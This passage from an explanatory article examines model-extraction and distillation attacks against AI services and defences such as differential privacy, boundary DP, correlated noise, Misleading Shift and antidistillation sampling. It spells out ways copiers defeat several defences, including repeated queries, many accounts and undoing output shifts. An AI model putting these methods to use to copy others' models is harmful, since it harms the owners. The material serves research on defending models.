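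The privacy guarantee has limits that matter more after a theft. If the hospital trained two models on the same records with ε = 2 each and a thief took both, the combined bound would be ε = 4. The bound also doesn't cover what the thief learns elsewhere. If a rival's own training data includes one of the hospital's records, the rival's model can memorise the record from that data.

### Why some texts list DP as a defence against extraction

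Some of the confusion comes from the word "extraction", which can mean copying a model or recovering its training data. In the talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) describes the aim of DP fine-tuning as protecting fine-tuning datasets from "extraction attacks". DP training does limit these attacks on data, but a reader could easily think the phrase refers to copying the model.

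Other texts do mean copying a model. Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, mention membership inference and model extraction together, then write that DP "has shown effectiveness in defending against such attacks". This is true of membership inference, but the definition of DP gives no such protection against extraction. The DP they test is noise added during training.

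In a textbook chapter in *Winning the Battle for Secure ML*, Maaroof (2025) introduces DP as noise in "query responses or training processes" and then writes that it offers "limited protection" against model extraction. The chapter adapts NIST's taxonomy, which states that DP gives no guarantee. "Limited protection" might fairly describe noise in query responses, which at least changes what a copier receives, but Maaroof doesn't specify which kind of noise the phrase refers to.

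Noise can also go into the finished weights. Zagardo (2024), in *Too Good to be True?*, proposes training a model once and adding Gaussian noise afterwards, so that the owner can try several noise levels without retraining. The purpose is again to protect training records. The method needs to know how far one record can move the weights, which Zagardo gives as

ΔW = E · η · C / (N · B),

where E is the number of passes through the data, η the step size, C the clipping limit, N the number of records and B the batch size.

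This figure looks too small. With clipped gradients averaged over a batch, one record can move the weights by up to ηC/B in each pass, or EηC/B in total. That is N times Zagardo's figure, and N was 1,000 in the paper's tests. The record also has an indirect effect, because every later step starts from slightly different weights.

Zagardo adds a second amount of noise, fitted to make the results resemble those of ordinary DP training. This amount hardly depends on ε, falling by about 30% as ε rises from 0.1 to 10. The paper reports that membership inference did about equally well against both kinds of model, but such a test can't replace a valid bound on one record's effect.

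Even with a correct bound, this method would not keep a model secret. An owner who released only the noisy weights would hide the exact originals, but anyone with the noisy weights would have a fully working copy of the released model.

### How easily attackers copy DP-trained models

A method without a guarantee might still make copying harder in practice. Trieu, Javadi Jahantigh and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, tested this on a small network that classifies sensor recordings. They trained it on 3,601 recordings at eleven noise levels, from σ = 0.1 to σ = 2.0. The simulated attacker took 15% or 30% of the test recordings, made an equal number of slightly altered ones, asked the target model to label them all, and trained a copy without DP on those labels. The researchers compared the two models' accuracy on the remaining recordings,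 averaged over five runs.

They conclude that more noise makes extraction harder, but for the attacker with 30% of the recordings, the copy came closer to the target's accuracy as noise increased. The copy was 9.7 percentage points less accurate than the target at σ = 0.1, 5.2 points at σ = 0.5 and 2.4 points at σ = 2.0. At σ = 0.1, where the gap was largest, ε was at least in the tens of thousands, so DP offered practically no privacy.

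With 15% of the recordings, the gap between the target's accuracy and the copy's was about 10 points near σ = 0.5 and about 5 points at σ = 2.0. The gap narrowed because the noise hurt the owner's model much more than the attacker's. From the lowest noise level to the highest, the target's accuracy fell from about 72% to about 60%, on a two-class task where guessing gives about 50%. The copy's accuracy fell only from roughly 57% to 55%.

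A gap in accuracy is also an indirect measure of copying, because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Ezzeddine and colleagues instead measured agreement, the share of test cases on which the copy gives the same answer as the original. One of their target models predicted whether house prices were above the median, and another used brain recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open. The attacker sent between 50 and 1,000 random queries. Each reply contained the model's prediction and a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision.

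For house prices, the copy reached 80% agreement after 1,000 queries when neither the model nor the explanations used DP. The highest agreement fell to 76% with a little noise in the model's training and to 75% with a moderate amount. Adding noise when training the program that generates the explanations lowered the highest agreement to 78% at the lowest noise level, 75% at the middle one and 72% at the highest. Noise again made the owner's model less accurate. In the brain-recording task, the highest noise level in the model's training reduced accuracy from 94% to 85%.

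Ezzeddine and colleagues present this as evidence that DP hinders extraction, and in their tests it did, by a few points. They report noise levels but not the resulting privacy budgets. Their attacker stopped at 1,000 queries, when agreement was still generally rising, while the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 ran to millions of exchanges.

DP training could even make some models easier to copy. *ML-Doctor* (2021) tested model stealing alongside three attacks on training data and found that stealing tended to succeed less where membership inference succeeded more. Because DP training reduces membership inference, it may make stealing easier, though this is only an inference from a correlation. The study also found that DP training could mitigate only some of the four attacks.

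### Conflicts with proof of ownership

An owner who cannot prevent copying may want to prove afterwards that a suspicious model is a copy. Szyller and Asokan tested whether three methods for doing this still work after DP training:

- **Backdoor watermarks.** The owner trains the model to give chosen labels to a few out-of-place images, such as pictures of clothing in a model that reads digits. If a suspicious model gives the same odd labels, it is probably a copy.
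- **Radioactive data.** The owner makes tiny changes to some of the training images. A model that learned from them has a lower error on the changed images than on the originals.
- **Dataset inference.** The owner compares how far training images and other images lie from the model's decision boundaries. A copy tends to show the same differences as the original.

They used image sets of digits, clothing, and animals and vehicles, and trained each combination ten times with ε = 3. The watermark was 100 images, and radioactive data made up 10% of the training set. Each cell below gives the result without DP, then with it.

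| Method and measure | Digits | Clothing | Animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark: images with the planted label | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% |
| Radioactive data: difference in error (at least 0.01 needed) | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.11 | 0.202 → 0.19 |
| Dataset inference: p-value (at most 0.001 needed) | below 10⁻³⁰ in both | below 10⁻³⁰ in both | below 10⁻³⁰ in both |

The watermark failed on all three sets because a model has to memorise the out-of-place images one by one, and clipping and noise prevent that. Radioactive data survived because thousands of changed images push the weights in the same direction, and DP training lets a model learn what many records have in common. The results for animals and vehicles are weaker evidence about useful models, because DP training had reduced the model's ordinary accuracy there from 92% to 38%.

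Szyller and Asokan then tried to restore the watermark by training on the 100 images without DP and on everything else with it. The watermark recovered to 97% for digits and 99% for clothing, but only to 67% for animals and vehicles, which they still count as a conflict. They leave open whether such a model is still differentially private. It should be for the other records, as long as the watermark images contain no private data. The training steps without DP use only those images and the current weights, so they count as further processing.

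These tests used the protected models themselves, so their results apply directly when a thief takes the weight file. A distilled copy might keep less of the evidence. Dataset inference has a more serious problem unrelated to DP. Szyller and Asokan found that it sometimes identified a model as stolen when someone had trained it independently on different data of the same kind, so an owner who relied on it could accuse an innocent competitor.

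## What if the whole model is treated as the record to hide?

DP training defines neighbouring inputs as two sets of training data, so it leaves the model unprotected. An owner who wants to protect the model can define neighbours differently. The most direct way is to treat any two models as neighbours, so that nobody who sees the answers can tell which model produced them. This is mathematically possible, but it makes the service useless to customers. Weaker definitions keep the service useful, but they also let a copier learn most of what customers are paying for.

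### A database with one entry

Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) already state the definition this requires in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, as DP on a database of size one, and they credit earlier work on randomised data with an equivalent requirement. Replacing the only record replaces the whole database, so every possible input is a neighbour of every other. The idea comes from surveys in which each person randomises their own data before handing it over, so they don't have to trust a curator. This arrangement is now called local DP, and randomised response is an example.

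For a model, the single entry is the complete set of weights W, and the procedure M is the service that answers a given question. Local DP then requires

Pr[M(W) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(W′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible answers and any two models W and W′, including an untrained one with random weights.

Suppose a customer asks a yes/no question that model A would answer "yes" and model B would answer "no". Suppose also that whichever model the service runs, it gives that model's answer with probability at least a.

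1. Running A, the service says "yes" with probability at least a.
2. Running B, it says "no" with probability at least a, so it says "yes" with probability at most 1 − a.
3. The definition allows the first probability to be at most e^ε times the second, so a ≤ e^ε(1 − a).
4. Solving for a gives a ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

Therefore, for at least one of the two models, the answers are right with a probability of at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 or 95% at ε = 3. Randomised response reaches this limit.

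An answer is "right" here if it matches the model's own, whether or not it is true. A service that always said "yes" would match A every time but never match B. The bound limits how much customers gain from the service using this particular model. If the service answers a question reliably at a small ε, it would answer it almost as reliably with random weights, so customers wouldn't need the model.

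Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, express DP as a limit on an attacker who tries to tell two inputs apart. The attacker can make two kinds of error, a false alarm (deciding on B when the truth is A) and a missed detection (deciding on A when the truth is B). DP is equivalent to

P(false alarm) + e^ε · P(missed detection) ≥ 1 − δ,

together with the same inequality with the two errors swapped. A copier who wants to know whether the service is running A or B can ask the question above and decide on A after a "yes". The copier is then correct exactly when the customer gets the model's own answer. Adding the two inequalities shows that the average success rate over the two models is at most (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε). The owner therefore can't improve the average by favouring one model, and a δ of one in a million makes no visible difference.

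Language models do much worse under this definition because each step has tens of thousands of possible answers. If m models would each choose a different token, then by the same argument, the service outputs the right token with probability at most e^ε/(m − 1 + e^ε). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this limit is 0.005% at ε = 1 and 31% at ε = 10. To produce the model's own token 95% of the time, the service would need an ε of about 13.8 for that token alone.

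### A thousand answers

Customers ask many questions, and the privacy budgets for the answers add up. Suppose the owner allows a total budget of ε = 1 for 1,000 yes/no answers, divides it equally and randomises each answer separately. Each answer then gets ε = 0.001, which limits its accuracy to 50.025%. The customer can expect 500.25 correct answers out of 1,000, compared with 500 from tossing a coin.

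Plain addition is pessimistic, as Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, explains with an example. If a curator adds Laplace noise to k statistics, the probability ratio can reach its maximum, but only when all k noise values are positive. This happens with probability 2^(−k), which for 1,000 statistics is about 10⁻³⁰¹. A guarantee with a small δ can ignore events that rare, so the owner can give each answer a larger share. The tighter theorem that Kairouz and colleagues quote from earlier work sets the total for k answers with budget ε₀ each at

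ε = kε₀(e^(ε₀) − 1) + ε₀√(2k ln(1/δ)).

With 1,000 answers, a total ε of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, each answer can have an ε of about 0.0058, and its accuracy can rise to about 50.1%. Kairouz and colleagues also derive the exact limit for separately randomised answers, which allows an ε of about 0.0075 per answer and an accuracy of about 50.2%.

An owner who knew all the questions in advance could choose the noise for the 1,000 answers together. The best such scheme slightly favours sets of answers that agree with the model on more than half the questions. If models can differ on any combination of the questions, the released answers agree with the model on an average of about 50.6% of the questions at ε = 1.

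A useful service would need a far larger privacy budget. Each answer that is right 95% of the time uses about 2.944 of the budget, so 1,000 answers use about 2,944 by plain addition. The guarantee would then allow a probability ratio of e^2,944, a number with 1,279 digits, which is too large to rule out anything a copier might do.

### Why people's records escape

Local DP works for surveys even though it puts the same limit on each answer. In the survey of 10,000 people described earlier, the estimated count at ε = 1 is typically off by only 96 people, because each person contributes little to the total and the random errors largely cancel. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues prove that, for averages in general, the number of people needed for an error of at most τ grows in proportion to 1/(ε²τ²), so halving either τ or ε takes four times as many people.

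A customer of an AI service wants the content of a single record, and there are no other records to average out its noise. A trusted curator does not help either, because replacing the model can change an answer from "yes" to "no". The noise then has to be large enough to hide the whole answer. By contrast, one person barely changes the average age of 10,000 people, so a little noise hides them.

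Local DP could still protect models in a survey of many developers. If 10,000 developers each used randomised response to report whether their model had passed a test, a regulator could estimate the total well. With ten developers, the estimate would typically be off by three at ε = 1, which is too inaccurate to be of much use.

### A large budget with a smaller promise

Some researchers accept a large ε and promise weaker protection. *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018) concerns federated learning, in which people's devices train a shared model and send in their updates instead of their data. The paper grants that when ε is far above 1, the definition of differential privacy is "almost vacuous" against an attacker who only has to distinguish two candidates. It argues that this attacker is unrealistic in large-scale learning, and that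 the noise can still keep an attacker from accurately reconstructing a person's data.

In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to a business that trains a model on its own documents. They consider DP needlessly strict here because the business owns and manages the data. They instead limit the probability that an attacker reconstructs a secret from the model. Their algorithm chooses how often training uses each document based on how much protection its secrets need, and it significantly outperformed DP-SGD on the whole dataset.

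An attacker's chance of guessing a secret exactly rises by at most a factor of e^ε. If the secret has a million equally likely values and ε = 3, the chance rises from one in a million to at most 20 in a million. The same ε would let an attacker distinguish two candidates with 95% accuracy, so a bound on reconstruction can still be useful when the ordinary guarantee is very weak.

This would help an owner who worried only about the exact weights, which have vastly more than a million possible values. It wouldn't prevent a functional copy, which can have different weights.

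### Models that differ in one weight

The owner could instead apply standard DP with weights as the records in place of people, so that two models are neighbours if they differ in one weight. In a model with a billion weights, changing one usually has little effect on an answer, so a small amount of noise might be enough. To prove the guarantee, the owner would need to bound how much changing any one weight can change any answer, which is hard for a deep network.

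The guarantee protects one weight from an attacker who knows all the others. But that attacker already has a working copy of the model, because a model usually works almost as well with one weight set to zero, and fine-tuning can repair the damage.

Group privacy gives little protection when models differ in many weights. At ε = 0.001 for one weight, the allowed ratio is e for models that differ in a thousand weights and e^1,000 for models that differ in a million. Two models trained separately differ in nearly all their weights, so if each has a billion, the ratio is e^1,000,000. The definition therefore protects what depends on a single weight but not what depends on many, which includes almost everything a customer values in a model.

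### Models that are close together

Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, replace the yes/no notion of a neighbour with a distance. Their definition, now usually called metric DP, requires

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for any two secrets x and x′, where d is the distance between them. Two secrets that are close together are hard to tell apart, and the protection weakens as the distance grows. Standard DP is the special case in which d counts the records that differ. One of their examples is a person who doesn't mind revealing that they are in Paris and not New York, but wants to hide where in Paris they are.

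The gain in accuracy can be large. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues consider a social network that publishes the earliest registration date in a group of users, with about 5,000 possible dates. Standard DP has to hide a change from any date to any other, so at ε = 0.1 the Laplace noise has a scale of 50,000 days, ten times the whole range. If the network needs that level of protection only for dates within five days of each other, the scale falls to 50 days.

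Researchers have applied metric DP to model weights. In *Group privacy for personalized federated learning* (Galli, Biswas and colleagues, 2022), each participant adds noise to the weights of a locally trained model before sending them to a server. The server groups similar models and trains a shared model for each group. *Advancing Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) states the aim that participants with similar weights should still send similar weights after adding noise. The method therefore depends on the server learning roughly what each participant's weights are, which an AI company selling access to its model would want to prevent.

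Unlike noise in the answers, noise in the weights uses the privacy budget only once, however many questions customers ask. But the noise grows with the number of weights, because Laplace noise for metric DP has an average length of n/ε in n dimensions. To limit the likelihood ratio to e for two models a distance r apart, the owner needs ε = 1/r, which makes the average length n·r. With a billion weights, the noise is on average a billion times as long as the distance between the two models.

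Suppose a model still works when the added noise is a tenth as long as its list of weights. With a billion weights, r, the largest difference the noise can hide, is then a ten-billionth of the weights' length. *Local Distribution Obfuscation via Probability Coupling* (2019) adds a small δ to the definition of metric DP, which allows a larger r. With Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise must be about 130,000 times as long as r, so the owner could hide differences of just under a millionth of the weights' length. Differences that small are still far too small to matter to a copier.

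Distance between weights is also a poor measure of how differently two models behave, because reordering the neurons in a layer can change the weights a lot without changing any answer. An owner could measure distance by the models' answers instead. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, and the service adds Laplace noise of scale 0.02 to each estimate. The published figure is within 0.06 of the model's own estimate 95% of the time. If two models' estimates differ by 0.01, any published figure is at most 1.65 times as likely under one model as under the other, so a single answer hardly distinguishes them. If their estimates differ by 0.5, a figure can be 72 billion times as likely under one as under the other.

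This noise would hinder attacks that need very precise answers, such as those that recover exact weights. A copier who wants only a functional equivalent can still train on the rough estimates that every customer gets. Even the fine detail becomes less safe as more estimates are released, because budgets add up under metric DP too. *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) makes this point about sentences, where randomising m words separately multiplies the budget by m. For the two models that differ by 0.01, the budget is 0.5 for one estimate and 500 for a thousand.

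### Models that differ in one skill

An owner may want to hide one of a model's skills, such as finding security flaws in software, but be willing to reveal most of the others. The neighbours are the model and a twin that lacks the skill but is otherwise the same. Metric DP can express this because Chatzikokolakis and colleagues allow an infinite distance between secrets that an observer may tell apart. The owner sets a small distance between the model and its twin and an infinite distance between all other pairs.

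The service doesn't need to add noise to questions that both models answer alike. On the others, it has to behave almost as if it lacked the skill. Suppose the model solves 80% of a class of security tasks and the twin solves 5%. The service has no other source of solutions, so it can't raise the twin's 5% and has to lower the model's success rate to at most e^ε × 5%, which is 5.5% at ε = 0.1 and 13.6% at ε = 1. If the owner spreads a total budget of 1 evenly over 100 tasks and randomises each separately, the limit on each task's success rate is 5.05%.

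The simplest way to comply is to refuse all such tasks, which gives ε = 0 for the skill if the service would also refuse them with the twin. This suits only an owner who doesn't intend to sell the skill, since it can't be both sold to buyers and hidden from them.

It may also be hard to say what the twin would be like. A model that couldn't find security flaws might also be worse at ordinary programming, in which case the limit would apply to the programming questions too.

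| Neighbouring models | What the guarantee hides | What a user loses | What a copier can still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two models | Which model is running | Every answer that depends on the model | Almost nothing |
| Two that differ in one weight | The value of any single weight | Little, if no single weight matters much | A working copy |
| Two that are close together | Small differences, for a limited number of answers | Precision | A rough copy, which may be good enough |
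| Two that differ in one skill | Whether the model has the skill | The use of that skill | Everything else |

### Neighbouring questions

The owner can also keep the model fixed and define neighbours as questions rather than models. Demelius and colleagues describe one such method, boundary DP, for models that sort inputs into classes. Many extraction attacks work by finding the boundary where the model's answer switches between classes, so the service adds noise only to its answers for inputs near that boundary. Those answers become unreliable, while the rest stay exact.

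Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, calculate how much accuracy users and a copier each lose when a service answers the yes/no questions in one region at random. If that region contains 20% of all questions, half of the random answers match the model by luck, so users get the model's own answer 90% of the time. The copier can't tell the original model from one that gives the opposite answer to every question in the region. Choosing between the two by tossing a coin gives a copy that agrees with the original on either 100% or 80% of questions, which is 90% on average. The noise therefore lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points for both the users and the copier.

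That result depends on the copier finding a model with those opposite answers as plausible as the original. A copier who knows something about the subject may be able to rule that model out, and would then lose less than the paying customers do.

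## Can changing a model's answers stop it being copied?

An owner who cannot hide a model completely might still alter its answers to make copying take more work or to make the copy worse. Adding fresh random noise to every answer does neither well, because a copier can average it away. Changes that follow a pattern across many answers are harder to remove, but the most effective ones require knowing how the copier will learn. The AI companies that reported progress against distillation in 2026 relied mostly on withholding part of the model's output.

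### Asking again and taking a vote

Suppose a service answers yes/no questions and flips each answer with probability 0.4, so a single answer matches the model's own 60% of the time. A copier who asks the same question 101 times and takes the majority gets the model's own answer about 98% of the time.

In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this. They treat extraction as active learning, in which the learner chooses its questions. Choosing well saves many queries. If a model outputs "yes" for every number above some threshold between 0 and 1, a copier who asks about random numbers needs roughly a thousand answers to locate the threshold to within 0.001, while one who always asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval needs ten.

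Their Proposition 1 concerns an attack that needs q exact answers and fails with probability at most β. Let ρ be the highest probability, over all questions, that the service flips its answer. If ρ is below one half, the copier can make an equally good copy from

8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/β)

noisy answers, with a probability of failure of at most 2β. The argument has three steps:

1. The copier runs the original attack but asks each question 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/β) times and uses the majority answer.
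2. The chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions. With this many, it is below β/q for each question.
3. The chance that any of the q majorities is wrong is therefore at most β. The original attack can also fail with probability β, which gives 2β in total.

The factor 8/(1 − 2ρ)² is 12.5 at ρ = 0.1, 200 at ρ = 0.4 and 20,000 at ρ = 0.49. Noise makes copying very difficult only when nearly half the answers are wrong, and customers then have little reason to pay for them.

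Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier with 64 inputs, trained on handwritten digits. They stopped each attack when the copy's weights were within 0.0001 of the original's, with both lists of weights scaled to length 1. Without noise, the attack took about 900 queries, or $0.09 at Amazon's price at the time. At ρ = 0.4, it took 36,546 queries, or $3.65. The two attacks used different algorithms, so the 41-fold difference doesn't measure the effect of noise alone. But it is far smaller than the proposition allows. With q = 900 and β = 1%, repeating every question would take about 2.05 million queries and cost $205. The algorithm for the noisy case needs far fewer queries because it is designed to tolerate wrong answers.

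Flipping answers at ρ = 0.4 is randomised response with ε = ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. Ponomareva and colleagues would call that strong protection for a single release. Adding ε over 36,546 answers gives a total of about 14,800, and the tighter theorem gives about 7,800 with δ at one in a million. The experiment is therefore consistent with differential privacy, which guarantees almost nothing at such totals.

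Proposition 1 no longer applies if the service is wrong at least half the time on some questions. In a design by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the owner learns a distribution of accurate linear models, and the service draws a new one for each question. These models agree on most inputs but often disagree near the boundary where the answer switches. The active learning attacks that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried could not recover the model.

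A simpler attack that learns from random inputs did work. Such an attack can multiply each input by its answer (+1 or −1) and average the results. The average points in roughly the same direction as the model's weights. Answering each query with a newly drawn model makes the average shorter but barely changes its direction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that an owner may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

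### Noise near the boundary

Boundary DP, the method that randomises only the answers near a model's decision boundary, tries to limit that sacrifice. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, designed it for classifiers with two labels. The service handles each new question as follows:

1. It computes the model's own label.
2. It moves each input up and down by a small distance Δ and computes the label again each time. If any of these labels differs from the first, the question lies in the zone around the boundary.
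3. Outside the zone, it returns the label unchanged. Inside, it keeps the label with probability 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε) and flips it otherwise.
4. It stores each randomised answer and gives the same one whenever somebody repeats the question.

The stored answers prevent a copier from asking the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer. Without them, Proposition 1 would apply, because the service returns the right label more than half the time even inside the zone.

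The name suggests a form of differential privacy, but the definition is different. Take two questions in the zone, with true labels y₁ and y₂. Boundary DP requires that, once an attacker has seen the service's two answers,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂] ≤ e^ε.

This formula limits what the attacker concludes, which depends on what the attacker believed before, whereas standard DP compares how probable an output is under two different inputs and so needs no assumption about the attacker's beliefs. The proof that the service satisfies this formula assumes that two questions' true labels are equally likely to agree or disagree before the attacker sees any answers. An attacker who knows that the questions are very similar may already be 95% sure that their labels agree. Those odds of 19 to 1 break the bound at any ε below 2.9, even if the service's answers reveal nothing.

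The values of ε aren't comparable either. At ε = 0.01, boundary DP keeps the true label 53.5% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of 0.14 for each answer in ordinary randomised response.

Zheng and colleagues write that a copier cannot learn the boundary beyond a set precision, however many questions the copier asks. But their definition covers only pairs of questions, and the answers to many different questions together reveal much more. At ε = 0.01, a copier could send 2,000 slightly different questions from a small region on one side of the boundary. The majority answer would be right about 99.9% of the time, and storing answers wouldn't prevent this because no question repeats. A copier could also use the exact answers outside the zone to find its two edges, then place the boundary halfway between them, because the zone extends equally far on both sides.

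Zheng and colleagues tested boundary DP on two tasks, recognising poisonous mushrooms and predicting whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. For each task they protected a logistic regression and a small neural network. With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, the defence lowered the agreement between copy and original inside the zone by up to 12%. After 20,000 queries, the service had changed less than 20% of its answers in three of the four cases. The fourth, a logistic regression on the income data, needed more noise.

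Changing ε had little effect on agreement. Lowering it from 0.64 to 0.01 cuts the share of labels in the zone that the service leaves unchanged from 78% to 53.5%, but agreement fell by at most 4%. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 had a larger effect, up to 12%. This is probably because the copies learned mostly from the exact answers outside the zone.

### Flooding the service with copies of a question

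In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked boundary DP by repeating questions. For a linear model, the attacker sends each question several times, averages the answers and then solves for the weights as if there were no noise. The attacker keeps doubling the repetitions until the averages are precise enough. For models that aren't linear, the attacker trains a copy on the averaged answers.

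On four datasets, including the mushroom data, the copied models' accuracy and their agreement with the original stayed above 80%, close to the results without any protection. But Yan and colleagues do not mention stored answers. If the service stores its answers as Zheng and colleagues describe, a repeated question always gets the same reply, so averaging the replies does not help the attacker. The attacker would have to vary the question slightly each time.

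The test also used ε = 1, at which the service leaves 84% of labels in the zone unchanged. If the service added fresh noise each time a query was repeated, the majority of nine answers would be right more than 99% of the time. At ε = 0.01, the setting Zheng and colleagues used in their main test, reaching the same reliability would take about 1,100 answers.

As a defence, Yan and colleagues propose reducing the privacy budget for each answer as more information leaks. A monitoring program compares the queries and answers with the model's training data and estimates the leakage so far, L. The budget for the next answer is then

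ε = √(p · (L_max − L)),

where L_max is the owner's limit and p sets the scale. In their example, where the limit is 10, each answer gets a budget of 1 at the start, 0.71 once the leakage reaches 5, and 0.32 once it reaches 9. At the limit the budget is zero.

This held the copies' accuracy to between 50% and 60% under flooding, on two-label tasks where guessing gives about 50%. The protected model's own accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the total budget and the leakage limit. Yan and colleagues say that the defence slows the attack but does not eliminate it, and that it works less well for models with many inputs.

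The service must also decide whose queries to count together. Zheng and colleagues had raised this problem with earlier monitoring methods. Because copiers can cooperate, the service has to count everybody's queries together, and it may then cut off honest customers. If it instead keeps a separate count for each account, a copier can open more accounts. The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts in total.

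### Errors that don't average out

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, offer a theory of which changes to answers work best. They consider models that output a number, such as a price or a probability, and a service that adds an error to each answer. The customers' loss, U, is the average squared error in the answers. The protection is the average squared difference between the copier's model and the original. It is measured assuming that the copier picks the best method from a given set and that the original is the hardest model of its kind to copy. They compare defences with the same U.

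If the noise in each answer is independent, the copier's error keeps shrinking as the number of queries n grows. For a model whose output changes at a limited rate as its inputs change, the error is proportional to (σ²/n)^(2/(2 + d)), where σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the number of inputs. A defender can do better by correlating the noise, so that long runs of answers are wrong in the same direction. If the correlation between two answers k queries apart falls off slowly, as k^(−γ) with γ between 0 and 1, the copier's error contains an extra term proportional to σ²n^(−γ). At γ = 0.1, that term is still a quarter of its original size after a million queries.

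The table applies these results to a model with two inputs and noise of a fixed size. The last row assumes the copier uses the nearest-neighbours method, which predicts each output by averaging the answers to similar questions.

| Change to the answers | Copier's squared error in the long run | After 100 times as many queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shrinks as 1/n | 100 times smaller |
| Independent noise | Shrinks as 1/√n | 10 times smaller |
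| Correlated noise, γ = 0.1 | Shrinks as 1/n^0.1 | 1.6 times smaller |
| The same constant added to every answer | Stays near U | No smaller |

Adding a constant works in this theory because it shifts every answer by the same amount, so averaging does not remove the error. Wang and colleagues prove that no other change with the same U gives a faster-growing advantage against nearest neighbours.

Correlated noise is less reliable if a copier uses many accounts. If each account gets its own independent sequence of errors, a copier with thousands of accounts can average them out. The company can prevent this by giving every account the same sequence, but then it has to coordinate its answers to all its customers. If the company receives questions in a batch, it can give similar errors to similar inputs. This makes the model harder to copy than correlating errors in the order the questions arrive,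 which is all the company can do if customers expect an immediate reply to each question.

Larger gains are possible when the owner knows the copier's method. Suppose the copier fits polynomials and uses a statistical rule to choose how complicated the curve should be. Wang and colleagues designed errors, called Order Disguise, that make the answers look as if they came from a more complicated curve than the real one. The copier then fits a curve that matches the altered answers where queries are common but is badly wrong elsewhere. In a test with a quadratic model and 20 to 500 queries, this was the only defence that made the copier's error larger than the customers' loss. To use it, the owner must know all the copier's queries in advance, as well as the copier's learning method.

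### A hate-speech detector

Wang and colleagues also tried to protect a detector that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic. Labelling its 159,566 training sentences would cost over $1,000 at one cent each. At one cent per query, a copier could reach 90% of the detector's performance for $10, or for about $50 using sentences from a different dataset.

Randomly shuffling some of the predicted probabilities barely affected the copies. An existing defence that makes confident predictions less confident also barely affected them. A third defence, which gave false answers to questions the detector was uncertain about, helped only a little. Wang and colleagues' method, Misleading Shift, was much more effective. It finds the label that is most common among the copier's queries and raises that label's score by the same amount in every answer. The copies then gave nearly every comment the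 same label.

The shift can change what an honest customer sees. Suppose the detector gives a comment a 60% chance of being toxic and the service adds 2 to the logarithm of the probability of "normal". After rescaling, the reported chance of "normal" rises from 40% to 83%, so the comment is no longer flagged as toxic.

A copier who suspected that Misleading Shift was in use could undo it. The shift moves the point at which the two labels are equally likely from 50% to 88%, so a copy that has learned the altered probabilities accurately only needs a new cut-off, and a small set of comments with known labels would be enough to find it. The experiment therefore shows only that Misleading Shift works against a copier who doesn't check the answers.

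### When the copy is as good as the service

Protecting the hidden model does little for its owner if a rival can sell an equally good service. Wang and colleagues measure how far a copy is from the hidden model, but customers receive only the altered answers. If the owner adds 0.2 to every estimate and the copier learns to do the same, the copy has a lasting error in the table because it is compared with the hidden model, even though it is exactly as good as the service. The same applies if the owner deliberately serves everyone a weakened model.

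Independent noise can make a copy match the model more closely than the service does. If a service flips 10% of its answers at random, customers get the model's own answer 90% of the time. A copier who averages out the noise can build a copy that gives the model's own answer close to 100% of the time.

For a company that sells its model's answers, a useful defence therefore has to make the copy worse than the altered service. Its errors must harm someone who trains on thousands of answers more than someone who reads one. Order Disguise did this against a known method, and Misleading Shift did it in the hate-speech test. A company that only wants to hide the exact original model, perhaps because its weights would help an attacker find ways to fool it, can accept a weaker standard.

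### Text that is harmful to learn from

Language models give a defender more freedom than classifiers do because there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Savani, Trockman and colleagues, describes a way to choose among them so that the text remains useful to read but harms a student model that trains on it. Normally a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Here it uses an adjusted score,

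score(token) = log p(token)/τ + λ · Δ(token),

where p is the model's own probability and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Δ estimates how much worse a student would become at some task after training on that token, and λ sets how much this counts.

The company doesn't know the student's weights, so it estimates Δ using a small model of its own as a stand-in. It calculates which direction to move the stand-in's weights to make the stand-in worse at the task, such as solving mathematics problems, and moves them slightly in that direction. Tokens that become more probable after the change get a positive Δ, because training a student to produce them would tend to move its weights in the same direction.

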